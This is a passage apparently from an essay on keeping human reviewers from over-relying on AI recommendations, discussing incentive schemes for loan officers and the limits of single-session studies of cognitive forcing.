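Payment is another possible remedy, given the effect of the larger bonus in the maze experiments. The lender in the loan example rewards officers for closing files, so each careful check costs them money. Paying them for correct decisions would be fairer, but the lender may not learn for years whether an approved borrower repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It could instead mix old applications with known outcomes into the officers' work and reward them for catching the system's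 errors on those. It would have to reward them equally for accepting correct recommendations, so that they don't gain by rejecting recommendations indiscriminately.

It is unclear how long any of these effects last. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing and similar strategies in single sessions. An officer who sees the same prompt thirty times a day may learn to click through it, but a one-hour experiment would be too short to show this.
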